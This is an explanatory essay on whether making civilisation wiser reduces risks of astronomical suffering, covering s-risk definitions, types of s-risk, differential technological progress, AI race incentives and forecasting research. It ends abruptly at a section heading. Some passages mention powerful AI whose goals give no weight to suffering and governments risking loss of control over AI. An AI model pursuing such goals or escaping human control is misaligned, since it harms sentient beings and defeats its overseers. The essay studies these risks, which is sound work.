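# Does improving civilisational wisdom reduce the risk of astronomical suffering?

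## What are s-risks, and what would make a civilisation wiser?

An s-risk, or "suffering risk", is a risk of events that cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. If humans or their successors settle other star systems or create minds in software, the future could hold vastly more beings than have ever lived. Even if only a small share of them were miserable, their total suffering would exceed all suffering to date. Nobody knows how likely this is.

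Many people who take s-risks seriously also want civilisation to become wiser: better at foreseeing consequences, acting together, examining its values and holding back when it should. But some of what people call wisdom could also increase s-risks, because a civilisation would need it to reach other stars and could not spread suffering there otherwise. Whether more wisdom means less risk depends a good deal on how "wisdom" and "risk" are defined.

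### How much suffering is "astronomical"?

In a widely used definition, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni explains that expected future suffering is the total found by weighting the suffering in each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. The total includes only suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control.

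Max Daniel used an older, simpler definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk *S-risks* (2017), where an s-risk is a risk of severe suffering so widespread that it would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. This standard is absolute because it uses Earth's past suffering as the benchmark, whereas Althaus and Gloor's is relative.

A made-up case shows how much the absolute and relative readings can differ. Suppose all the suffering on Earth to date is one unit, and there is a 1% chance that the future holds a million units and a 99% chance that it holds ten. Expected future suffering is then about 10,000 units. An event that would add 100 units is a plausible s-risk on the absolute reading, since that is a hundred times the suffering in all of history. It hardly qualifies on the relative reading, because 100 units is only about 1% of expected future suffering.

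Under the absolute definition, a civilisation spread over thousands of planets, with something like today's rate of agonising illness, would pass the threshold even if nothing had gone especially wrong. Anything that helps civilisation grow, including wisdom, then raises the risk almost automatically. Under the relative one, the question is whether wisdom makes the worst futures less likely. Some disagreement about the probability of s-risks is also disagreement about what the term means. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, but notes that people often use "s-risk" for outcomes worse than human extinction, and guesses that those are very unlikely.

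### Three ways it could happen

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by mechanism. In an *incidental* s-risk, suffering is a by-product of pursuing another goal. Those pursuing it may be indifferent to the suffering, or may dislike it but be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. DiGiovanni gives the example of a future civilisation that simulates the evolution of intelligent life in fine detail to learn what other civilisations it might encounter. If the simulated animals can feel anything (philosophers disagree about whether software could), many generations of them would suffer from starvation and predation. Removing the suffering would make the simulation less accurate, or would simply be inconvenient.

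An *agential* s-risk is one that somebody causes on purpose. For example, a vengeful dictator might gain lasting control of very advanced technology and use it to punish rule-breakers without limit. The motive may be sadism or hatred, but Baumann adds that one side in an escalating war may threaten to bring about the worst outcome it can to make the other yield, even if nobody values suffering for its own sake.

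*Natural* s-risks can arise without any powerful agent. Animals on many planets might be living with hunger, disease and predators, as wild animals do on Earth, with nobody to help them. If humans carried wildlife to those planets while making them habitable, Baumann would call the result incidental instead. He finds natural s-risks the least worrying type, partly because astronomers have seen no sign of alien life. DiGiovanni is more cautious, since the absence of visible alien intelligence does not show that the Milky Way's habitable planets, of which there may be billions, are free of sentient animals. That caution seems right, because the lack of visible signs is decent evidence against civilisations that build giant structures but very poor evidence against animals.

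Natural s-risks are a problem for the view that wisdom means holding back, because the harm comes from doing nothing. But intervening has its own risk. As DiGiovanni points out, a civilisation would have to settle space before it could relieve suffering there, and settling space would put it in a position to cause suffering of the other two types.

Baumann offers all these scenarios as informed guesses. He thinks the known scenarios together might make up only a small fraction of the total risk, since we may fail to foresee others, much as scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb. Even factory farming does not count as an s-risk on his definition, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude.

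### Extinction, and views that put the worst first

In 2002, before anyone spoke of s-risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is the standard example, but Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition in terms of extinction alone does not cover every case of interest. A universe full of misery would surely be a case it misses.

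Daniel treats s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, the worst in both the number of beings affected and the severity of what happens to each. He allows an exception for s-risks that are not existential risks, which the Center on Long-Term Risk essay illustrates with numbers. In its example, a future has 10<sup>35</sup> happy beings, and an event creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones. With only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, humanity has arguably still reached its potential, so there is no existential catastrophe. The event is still an s-risk, because it creates more than a million billion times as many sufferers as there are people alive today.

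Reducing the risk of extinction may increase s-risks, and vice versa, which is partly why *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025) examines the two together. If humanity dies out and leaves no successors, it will never run cruel simulations or fight wars between star systems, though artificial agents that displaced humanity could still do both. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, a few of them wonderful, many mixed and some appalling.

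Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on a forecast and on a value judgement. Write *H* for expected future happiness, *S* for expected future suffering, and *r* for the number of units of happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. Preventing extinction is then good, by that person's lights, only if

*H / S > r*.

Two people who share a forecast of 100 to 1 can still disagree about survival, which looks very good if *r* is 1 and very bad if *r* is 1,000. People's forecasts also differ. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) put the ratio at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor consider that far too high, because the future is so uncertain that an extreme ratio would need enormous evidence. They accept that the ratio is probably above one if great happiness and great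 suffering count equally.

A moral view is *downside-focused* if, in practice, it prioritises preventing the worst outcomes, especially intense suffering, over creating good ones. A high *r* can make a view downside-focused. Some philosophers go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the most intense suffering. Others accept the Asymmetry, the claim that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Because the definition concerns priorities in practice, factual beliefs can also make a view downside-focused. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might still focus on the worst outcomes if they conclude that these are easier to prevent than utopia is to build.

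People who hold none of these views still have reasons to want s-risks reduced. Nearly everyone agrees that suffering is bad, other things being equal, but people disagree a great deal about what makes a future good. Someone unsure which moral theory is right can therefore expect preventing extreme suffering to be good under most of them. Creating vast happiness without vast suffering also requires reaching a narrow range of outcomes, while avoiding a whole class of terrible ones may take less precision. Few people have tried to reduce s-risks, which suggests that some easy opportunities remain.

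These reasons don't make s-risks everybody's first priority. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel explicitly rejects the argument that the worst risks must be the best ones to work on, because probability and the chance of making a difference count too. The agreement also depends on how the suffering is prevented. Almost anyone would support sparing the 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in the example above, but far fewer would support doing so by preventing the other 10<sup>35</sup> from existing.

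### Four parts of wisdom

People who hope for civilisational wisdom describe it as having at least four parts. *Foresight* is the ability to predict an action's effects, including those on beings who are far away or very unlike oneself. *Coordination* is the ability to act together by making agreements, keeping them and dealing with any party unwilling to cooperate. *Moral reflection* is careful examination of one's values, which may change them. *Restraint* is the willingness and ability to forgo ventures whose risks are too high or too poorly understood.

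Foresight and coordination increase a civilisation's competence, its ability to achieve its aims, good or bad. A slave-trading empire can use both. Moral reflection can change the aims themselves, and restraint rules out some actions whatever the aims are.

This list deliberately leaves out benevolence. If "wise" already meant "compassionate towards every sentient being", it would be close to true by definition that wisdom reduces s-risks, and we would not learn whether better forecasts or treaties help. A civilisation could forecast brilliantly, honour every treaty and debate its values for a thousand years, and still conclude that simulated animals do not matter. But as Althaus and Gloor put it, "good values alone are not sufficient" for good outcomes. People who love nature might seed lifeless planets with forests and deer without considering that many of the fawns would suffer and die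 young.

Raw power, such as energy, computing and rockets, is also separate, and it can grow while wisdom doesn't. The Center for Reducing Suffering sees danger in this because technology will probably give humanity unprecedented power, and using it irresponsibly could lead to astronomical suffering. Power and wisdom still overlap somewhat, since societies also need foresight and coordination to build powerful things. A civilisation could therefore be capable enough to attempt something enormous but not to finish it safely, perhaps ending in a near miss that is far worse than plain failure.

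### Can a whole civilisation have such traits?

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, discusses whether a civilisation can itself be wise or cautious, or whether only the people in it can. On a *summative* account, a group has a virtue when most of its members do, while on a *non-summative* account, the group can have the virtue through its institutions and procedures. His most convincing example is science. Individual researchers are biased and make mistakes, but the system of checks around them slowly removes the mistakes, so the community can be more truthful than its members.

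Philosophers who accept group virtues disagree about whether motives matter. Miranda Fricker's account requires members to commit jointly to an end because it is good, and then to achieve it reliably. On another account, which Sandberg takes from Beggs, only behaviour matters, so even a market of selfish traders could count as virtuous if it reliably made everyone prosperous. Motives matter for s-risks because they can affect whether good behaviour lasts, even though good intentions alone do nothing for a victim. Sandberg observes that a world of mutual nuclear terror can be peaceful for bad reasons, and such a peace could end as soon as the balance of terror shifts.

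Another objection is that history follows laws no one chooses, much as a gas has a definite pressure however its molecules move. Sandberg replies, following Karl Popper, that new ideas start with individuals, nobody can predict them, and some change the course of history. The monetary order agreed at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, for example, depended a lot on who attended. The opposite objection is that history is too chaotic for a civilisation to have any character. Sandberg answers that institutions exist to produce regular behaviour and often succeed.

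These arguments show that a civilisation *could* have virtues, but Sandberg does not claim that humanity has many of them now. He thinks humanity's capacity to act as one agent is weak, because no institution has enough control over what states do. He also does not treat a strong central authority as the answer. A world government might cut risks effectively and still be, in his words, "a profoundly unvirtuous state".

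Sandberg's candidate virtues match the four parts fairly well. Honesty and intellectual humility serve foresight, peace and global cooperation depend on coordination, and caution and patience come close to restraint. For moral reflection, he cites the "long reflection", William MacAskill's idea of a period in which humanity decides what to do with its future. Its advocates usually place it after the great dangers have passed, but Sandberg replies that virtue is needed sooner. But Sandberg writes about existential risk, and his cautious civilisation is mainly careful about its own survival. A civilisation could be very good at surviving and still cause an s-risk that falls entirely on others.

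### Why the parts may give different answers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Sandberg counts among the successes of global coordination, shows that a civilisation can improve in one part of wisdom without improving in others. Chemists had found that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light, and governments agreed to phase them out. This took foresight, coordination and some restraint, but no rethinking of values, because the treaty protected the governments' own citizens. Humanity could reach many more such agreements without coming any closer to asking whether simulated animals matter.

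So there may be no single answer to whether wisdom reduces s-risks. Better foresight should expose harmful by-products before they grow, but it also makes enormous projects feasible. Better coordination should make wars and threats rarer, but a united civilisation could also lock in bad values, making them very hard to reverse. The results of moral reflection depend on people's initial views and on which arguments persuade them. Restraint looks like the safest of the four, but it does nothing for animals already suffering on other planets.

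The mix of abilities that make up a civilisation's wisdom may matter more than their total. A civilisation that plans and cooperates very well but has never learned to leave a tempting project alone may be more dangerous than a less capable one that has.

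## Why might a wiser civilisation cause less suffering?

Hardly anyone wants astronomical suffering. If it ever comes about, a likely explanation is that somebody was in a hurry, didn't understand what they were building or was afraid of losing to a rival. That thought leads to an argument for making civilisation wiser:

1. Much of the suffering to expect in the long-term future would be an unintended by-product of haste, ignorance or rivalry.
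2. A wiser civilisation would be less hasty, less ignorant and less prone to destructive rivalry.
3. Greater wisdom would not add as much suffering by other routes as it removed by these.
4. So a wiser civilisation would cause less expected suffering.

The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 3. Foresight and coordination also help people build very large projects, so total suffering could rise even if each one were less likely to go wrong.

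For premise 1, Althaus and Gloor point to evolution as a precedent. Natural selection has no aims, yet it produced vast numbers of hungry, diseased and hunted animals. They expect something similar from powerful artificial intelligence (AI) whose goals give no weight to suffering, since it would accept any amount of suffering for a slight gain. They add that there are many routes to such an outcome and only one has to occur. With 20 independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 33%. But the real routes aren't independent, because several require that software can suffer. If it can't, none of those can occur.

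The Industrial Revolution is also a precedent. It made people richer but led to factory farming, without anyone intending the harm to animals. DiGiovanni reports that the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and that the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020.

### Understanding before power

If haste and ignorance are the problem, the order of discoveries matters. In 2002 Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a profitable technology, but that people can influence which technologies come first. He wanted vaccines developed early, for instance, and biological weapons as late as possible, an approach he called *differential technological development*. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later widened the idea to *differential intellectual progress*, which means prioritising intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that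 increases it.

Brian Tomasik applied the idea to suffering in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013, updated 2015). He worries that fast technological development will create extremely powerful tools, especially AI, before society works out how to use them well. In an arms race, a team has to build whatever will win, even if the result is much worse than what the team wanted and ignores what everyone else wanted. Tomasik expects hurried builders to leave out safeguards against, for example, scientific simulations whose inhabitants can suffer.

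There is good reason to think developers in a race would drop such safeguards early. DiGiovanni points out that protection against rare worst cases does nothing for average performance at economically useful tasks, so a racing developer gains little from it. Economists have modelled this pressure, and according to the survey of earlier work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety.

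Tomasik imagines that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology very rapidly, to the verge of building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved rapidly too, but they would have missed the centuries of learning that slower development allowed. He thinks they would have made worse decisions about AI than people would today.

A toy calculation (not Tomasik's) shows why the speed of technological progress could matter. Suppose a society gains one unit of wisdom a year from experience, plus half a unit for each technological step, and dangerous machines become possible at step 100. At one step a year, it reaches them after 100 years with 150 units of wisdom. At two steps a year, it gains more wisdom each year but reaches them after only 50 years, with 100 units.

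Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a different change, in which every kind of progress moves forward by a year. In the toy case, if wisdom moved forward too, the society would reach the machines a year earlier, and would be exactly as wise at that point as it would have been without the change. So Tomasik's argument is about whether power grows faster than understanding, and isn't a case against progress in general.

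For this reason, he thinks advances in social science are generally good, and that the humanities and pure natural sciences probably help too, though less for the same effort. He thinks technology as a whole may do net harm, with many exceptions, such as the internet, which made Wikipedia possible. He also wants more people to ask philosophical questions, such as which futures to avoid and how much control anyone has over them, and he wants institutions that make cooperation easier. He would lean slightly towards advising a young relative to study physics with philosophy rather than electrical engineering. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, suggests calling all this "differential progress", since spreading democracy or tolerance isn't always an intellectual advance.

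He would least like to speed up technologies such as computer hardware and artificial consciousness. Cheaper hardware would let more groups, including extreme ones, join an AI race and would leave less time for reflection. Artificial consciousness should wait for a more humane society, because somebody might otherwise sell violent video games whose enemies really feel pain.

He advocates wisdom but is unsure about better forecasting, and has more confidence in moral reflection and cooperation. He lists forecasting tournaments and prediction markets (where people bet on future events) under a heading that ends in two question marks. He expects them to speed up technology indirectly, thinks armies might use them, and doubts that they encourage compassion as much as philosophy does.

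He also warns against *selective* reflectiveness. If the people making fast breakthroughs kept going while everyone else slowed down to think, careful people would be less likely to win the race. He doesn't think this rules out one country slowing down alone. Most civilian technology spreads across borders anyway, and he guesses that slower American work on weapons would reduce the pressure on other countries. But he would much prefer people everywhere to become more cautious at once.

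For evidence, Tomasik relies on analogies, such as slow-growing crystals having fewer defects, and on his view that understanding, institutions and norms have improved almost steadily through history. But the centuries after the Middle Ages also brought the Atlantic slave trade and factory farming. People clearly gained knowledge over time, but they came to care about those they exploited much less reliably. Tomasik is also unsure about economic growth, because it encourages trade and democracy but also helps more countries to compete in arms races, and a cold war could slow the economy while speeding up weapons research. Still, it is hard to believe that a medieval king would have handled general AI better than a modern government. The thought experiment supports the claim that developing AI later is usually better, but it doesn't show that doing so would be safe.

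### How wisdom could block each type of s-risk

An *incidental* s-risk develops when people adopt a goal, the most efficient way to reach it hurts somebody, nobody acts in time, and the method spreads until it is very hard to abandon. Baumann's example is artificial minds that learn. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so punishing signals might make artificial minds learn efficiently too.

Suppose a method could create trillions of minds that might suffer. Foresight would lead people to investigate whether the minds could suffer before the method spread. Coordination would help if a painless method were slower, because a company that adopted it alone might lose customers to a crueller competitor. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. If nobody could tell whether the minds suffered, restraint would mean not making them yet.

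An *agential* s-risk requires someone with enough power who wants to cause suffering or threatens it to get their way. Better foresight makes such a person more dangerous, so others have to stop them before they gain power. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to go along with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). People who enjoy cruelty may therefore be unusually keen on power and good at getting it. A wiser civilisation would notice these traits and keep such people out of high office.

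Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, also suggests reducing political polarisation to make severe conflict less likely. Existing laws against extortion seem to work fairly well, so he suggests that lawyers study how to extend them to states, multinational companies and new kinds of actors. Ideally, nobody would have enough technology to cause an s-risk alone, but Baumann finds it hard to see how to arrange that. He admits that the rule of law might break down in the extreme situations that matter most. Keeping cruel people from power looks more dependable to me than restraining them afterwards, but it has to happen before they control the technology.

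For *natural* s-risks, a civilisation has to be both able and willing to help. DiGiovanni lists the reasons why people do so little for wild animals today, although they could distribute vaccines or contraceptives: some don't care, some have other priorities, and some fear that intervening would accidentally do more harm. Better forecasting removes only the last reason. It might also weaken the others indirectly if people tend to dismiss suffering they can't prevent, because their concern could then grow with their ability to help. But a future civilisation might prefer to spend its resources on itself, or might value untouched nature for its own sake.

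Premise 1 doesn't fit all three types equally well. It fits accidents and wars that grow out of rivalry, but sadists cause suffering on purpose, and predation on a distant planet isn't caused by anyone's haste. Wisdom might still reduce suffering in those cases, but mostly through good institutions and concern for others.

### Why people with different values can support it

People who want a vast, happy civilisation and people who mainly want to prevent suffering both have reason to fear a careless arms race, which is why Tomasik calls greater reflectiveness "positive-sum". When nobody has to rush, they have time to find a compromise, and each side can expect to get more of what it wants.

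Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, compares work on general risk factors for astronomical suffering to general health advice. A doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Similarly, people can work on conditions that make many disasters more likely, such as fanaticism or strong incentives to ignore harm. His list of shared aims includes better "institutional epistemics", meaning how organisations form and check their beliefs. He also expects the risk factors to worsen each other, so he would rather keep all of them fairly low than eliminate any one. That would favour broad improvements in wisdom, although he supports his view with the medical analogy rather than measurements.

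Common ground is especially valuable to people with unpopular views. If a small group lobbies against space settlement and a larger group lobbies for it, much of the effort cancels out, and the small group probably loses. If it supports better institutions instead, it gains allies. Althaus and Gloor hope that optimists and pessimists about the future can together outdo those who don't care about it. In a political system that encourages compromise, even a minority's votes could win some protection for beings that can't represent themselves.

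But Tomasik points out that a change can give everyone more resources and still leave some people worse off by their own standards. He imagines two Stone Age tribes, one that loves untouched nature and one that wants to develop the land. As long as neither knows how to develop it, the nature-lovers get their way by default. If both become wiser, development becomes possible, and the nature-lovers may lose even if they gained more wisdom than the other tribe.

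Tomasik considers the example somewhat misleading, because wiser tribes could also agree on modest development with nature reserves instead of fighting a war. But while that agreement is better for the nature-lovers than losing a war, it is still worse for them than the Stone Age was. Someone who fears that space settlement will spread suffering is in a similar position today to the nature-lovers in the Stone Age, since nobody can yet settle space.

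His other example is shelters that would help humanity recover from a near-extinction catastrophe. Many altruists want them, but Tomasik expects suffering reducers to oppose them, because shelters make space settlement more likely without making the settlers more humane. Suppose ten people work for shelters and one works against them, and the work done depends on the difference, which is nine. If education multiplies both groups by 100, the difference becomes 900. The shelters then have 100 times as much net support, even though the opponents' share of the population, which is what would count in an election, hasn't changed.

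A minority can't assume that making everyone wiser will serve its values. It has to ask what the majority would do with the extra ability. Tomasik guesses, from intuition, that most of the resulting work would be good for both suffering reducers and happiness increasers, with shelters as an exception. Whether greater wisdom serves the minority depends a good deal on whether he is right.

### What if decision-makers accept the suffering?

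The weakest part of the argument is the word "unintended" in premise 1. Baumann's definition of an incidental s-risk covers people who know about the suffering but won't make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Slaveholders could see what slavery did to people. The conditions on factory farms are also public knowledge, and ignorance can hardly explain why the industry kept growing for 50 years.

A simple model shows what foresight can and can't do here. Suppose a project would cause an amount of suffering *D*, and the people in charge believe this will happen with probability *p*. They would give up *w* units of their own benefit to prevent one unit of suffering, and a painless version of the project would cost them *C* extra. They choose the painless version only if

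*w × p × D > C*.

Let *D* be a million, *w* be 0.01 and *C* be 500. If they think the chance of suffering is 1%, the left side is 100 and they choose the cruel version. If better forecasting shows that the chance is 20%, the left side rises to 2,000 and they choose the painless one. Now let *w* be 0.0001, so that they care a hundred times less. Even if they are certain that the suffering will happen, the left side is only 100, so better forecasting doesn't change their choice.

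Foresight therefore helps when people care somewhat but are mistaken about the facts. If they hardly care, either *w* has to rise or *C* has to fall. Moral reflection might or might not raise *w*, and technology might lower *C*. DiGiovanni mentions that cultivated meat, grown from cells without raising an animal, may eventually eliminate the demand for animal products. If so, shoppers could stop causing animals to suffer without caring about them any more than they do now. This counts against a general preference for wisdom over technology, though Tomasik's ranking allows for such exceptions.

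Rivalry also increases *C*, because whoever invests in safety may fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended partly on their opponent's last move and partly on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices may come from the competition itself, and not only from underestimating the risk. The participants were individuals playing a game, but governments could reason in the same way. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

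In such cases coordination can work even when foresight doesn't. If all the competitors accept the same enforceable rule, none of them falls behind by obeying it, and the remaining sacrifice may be small enough for even fairly indifferent people to make.

Foresight may still matter more in races than this suggests, because the racers may be wrong about their own interests. Those who favour racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that the race to artificial general intelligence is different, because the prize may be smaller than it looks and racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If they are right, a clear-sighted but selfish government would slow down.

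It would do so for its own sake, however, which limits how far the point extends to s-risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two competing firms face a common risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The danger restrains them because the disaster would hit them too. If the victims were simulated animals, the firms would have no selfish reason to slow down, even if they were certain of the suffering.

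## Can collective judgement be improved, and do the gains reach the questions that matter here?

The case for a wiser civilisation assumes that people can become wiser by trying, and there is good experimental evidence that they can, at least in foresight. Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five university-based groups to compete at predicting world events. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, thousands of forecasters made over a million forecasts on hundreds of questions, which typically had an answer within 12 months.

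The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments inside the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes.

### How to score a forecast

One of the questions was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 90% chance that he will, and so a 10% chance that he won't. The *Brier score* adds up the squared gaps between these probabilities and what happens, counting an outcome as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If Berlusconi leaves, the score is

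(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.

If he stays, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.42 if they report 70% and a worse one, 0.50, if they report 90%. Reporting 90% scores better only if the event happens.

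### What made forecasters better

The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, of whom 1,593 gave probabilities directly and the rest traded in prediction markets. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men and 76% were US citizens, so they weren't a cross-section of humanity. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, about 45 minutes of training in looking for similar past cases, averaging several estimates and watching for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone and others in online teams, where they could share news and criticise each other's reasoning. In the second year, the 60 best performers from the first year (the top 2%, or "superforecasters") worked in five elite teams.

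These are the average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

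In the middle two weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork cut the error of untrained people by about 18%. These are decent gains for so little effort, and they lasted. A later review, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), put the gain from training at 6% to 11% each year and found that teams beat independent forecasters four years in a row.

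The superforecasters' scores are harder to interpret. Their error was about half that of untrained people working alone, and they didn't slip back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky. But the researchers picked them for their skill and put all of them in elite teams, so the comparison can't show how much the teams added. A government could extend the training and teamwork to everybody, but not the gains that came from selecting the best 2%.

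Combining forecasts helped further. The project started with simple averages, then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It also pushed the averages away from 50%, so that 70% might become 90%. This makes sense if many people reach 70% from different evidence, because their combined evidence is stronger than what any one of them has. Teams of superforecasters did not need this correction, because they had already shared what they knew.

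Mellers and colleagues say that over half of the improvement from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise, or random scatter in people's judgements. They had expected these methods to work mainly by reducing biases such as overconfidence. The finding is encouraging for ordinary forecasting but less so for s-risks. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but it can't reveal a possibility that everyone has overlooked, and Baumann suspects that most s-risk scenarios have been overlooked in this way.

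Pushing averaged forecasts towards the extremes could even do harm here. The review warns that it can do great damage when a few events are vastly larger than the rest and the historical record is misleadingly uneventful. S-risks fit this description fairly well. Lowering a 5% chance of disaster to 1% because nothing like it has happened before would be a bad mistake if the 5% were right.

Researchers have also combined human and machine forecasts. In a later project funded by IARPA, forecasters could consult statistical predictions of things like the price of petrol in Nairobi, and an algorithm weighted both kinds of forecast partly by past accuracy. The combination beat human forecasters alone. Another team combined human estimates with a statistical model to predict which vaccine trials would succeed, and did better than the model alone. But both projects could learn from records such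 as old prices or the results of earlier trials, and no comparable records exist for civilisations settling other stars.

### From months to decades

Questions in the tournament's first two years stayed open for 102 days on average. The extrapolation in *How feasible is long range forecasting* is at least compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer horizons, but a former prediction-market trader wrote in a reply to it that no general answer exists. For example, people can predict that the Sun will still exist in ten years but not how a coin tossed then will land.

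There is little direct evidence on how well people forecast decades ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both sets of forecasts covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 set also covered which borders would change.

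On nuclear weapons, specialists did clearly better than the others, with an average error of 0.034 against 0.057. These figures use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above. Specialists also beat the rule of predicting that nothing would change. On borders, specialists did about as well as the others (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with time about 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

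So some foresight over 25 years is possible. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects with known causes to give the forecasters a fair chance of success, and they stress that the samples were small and the forecasters hurried. They also found that the specialists' advantage would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before 2022. This is discouraging for s-risks, because the events of interest are much more like a nuclear war than like Pakistan's nuclear tests.

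In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. But individuals, including superforecasters, failed to beat two crude rules, which assume either that nothing changes or that the present trend continues.

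They were also surprised by fast progress in one technology and slow progress in another. Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as they did, in July 2025. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Neither result is evidence about suffering, but people who misjudge how fast technologies arrive will also misjudge how long they have to prepare.

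The most important result for this topic is that the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-run questions and how likely they thought catastrophes were by 2100. Outsiders therefore can't yet use a good record on next year's events to decide whose view of the next century to trust. They could have deferred to the good forecasters if those forecasters had agreed with each other about the distant future.

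### Questions that never resolve

Even waiting a century might not settle who was right. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked at past long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to judge. Others are precise but can't be checked, for instance because nobody still measures what they predicted.

Forecasters' accuracy is also hard to compare when the disasters they predict are rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%, a fiftyfold disagreement. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.000002 and 0.005, so both look nearly perfect. It would take many similar cases to tell them apart, and with s-risks there may be only one.

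Some methods work even when the researcher doesn't know the correct answer. In one, people give their own answer and predict what others will say, and the researcher picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. Mellers and colleagues give the example of the capital of California. Many people wrongly say Los Angeles and expect others to agree. Those who know it is Sacramento expect many others to get it wrong, so Sacramento turns out more popular than predicted. The method can find knowledge that only a minority has, but it is much less useful if nobody has the knowledge yet, which may be the case for whether software can suffer.

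No event could settle a value judgement, but people who organise *deliberative polls* try to improve these judgements too. They survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them question experts and argue in small groups, and then survey them again. *Citizens' assemblies* work similarly but usually meet for longer and end by making recommendations. A follow-up survey can show whether people remember what they learned and whether they kept their new opinions.

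But opinions about how much a simulated animal matters can't be given a Brier score, as forecasts can. If the share of a sample who cared about such animals rose from 40% to 60% after a discussion, that would be an improvement only if the animals do matter. Organisers can check that the process was fair and that people understood the facts. Both are worthwhile, and they may be all that anyone can measure.

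Discussion also doesn't always change minds. The same 2022 tournament rewarded people for persuading each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. These were capable people discussing factual questions. Disagreements about s-risks combine such questions with deep differences over values, so it would be surprising if discussion resolved them faster.

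### How better tools can lead to worse judgement

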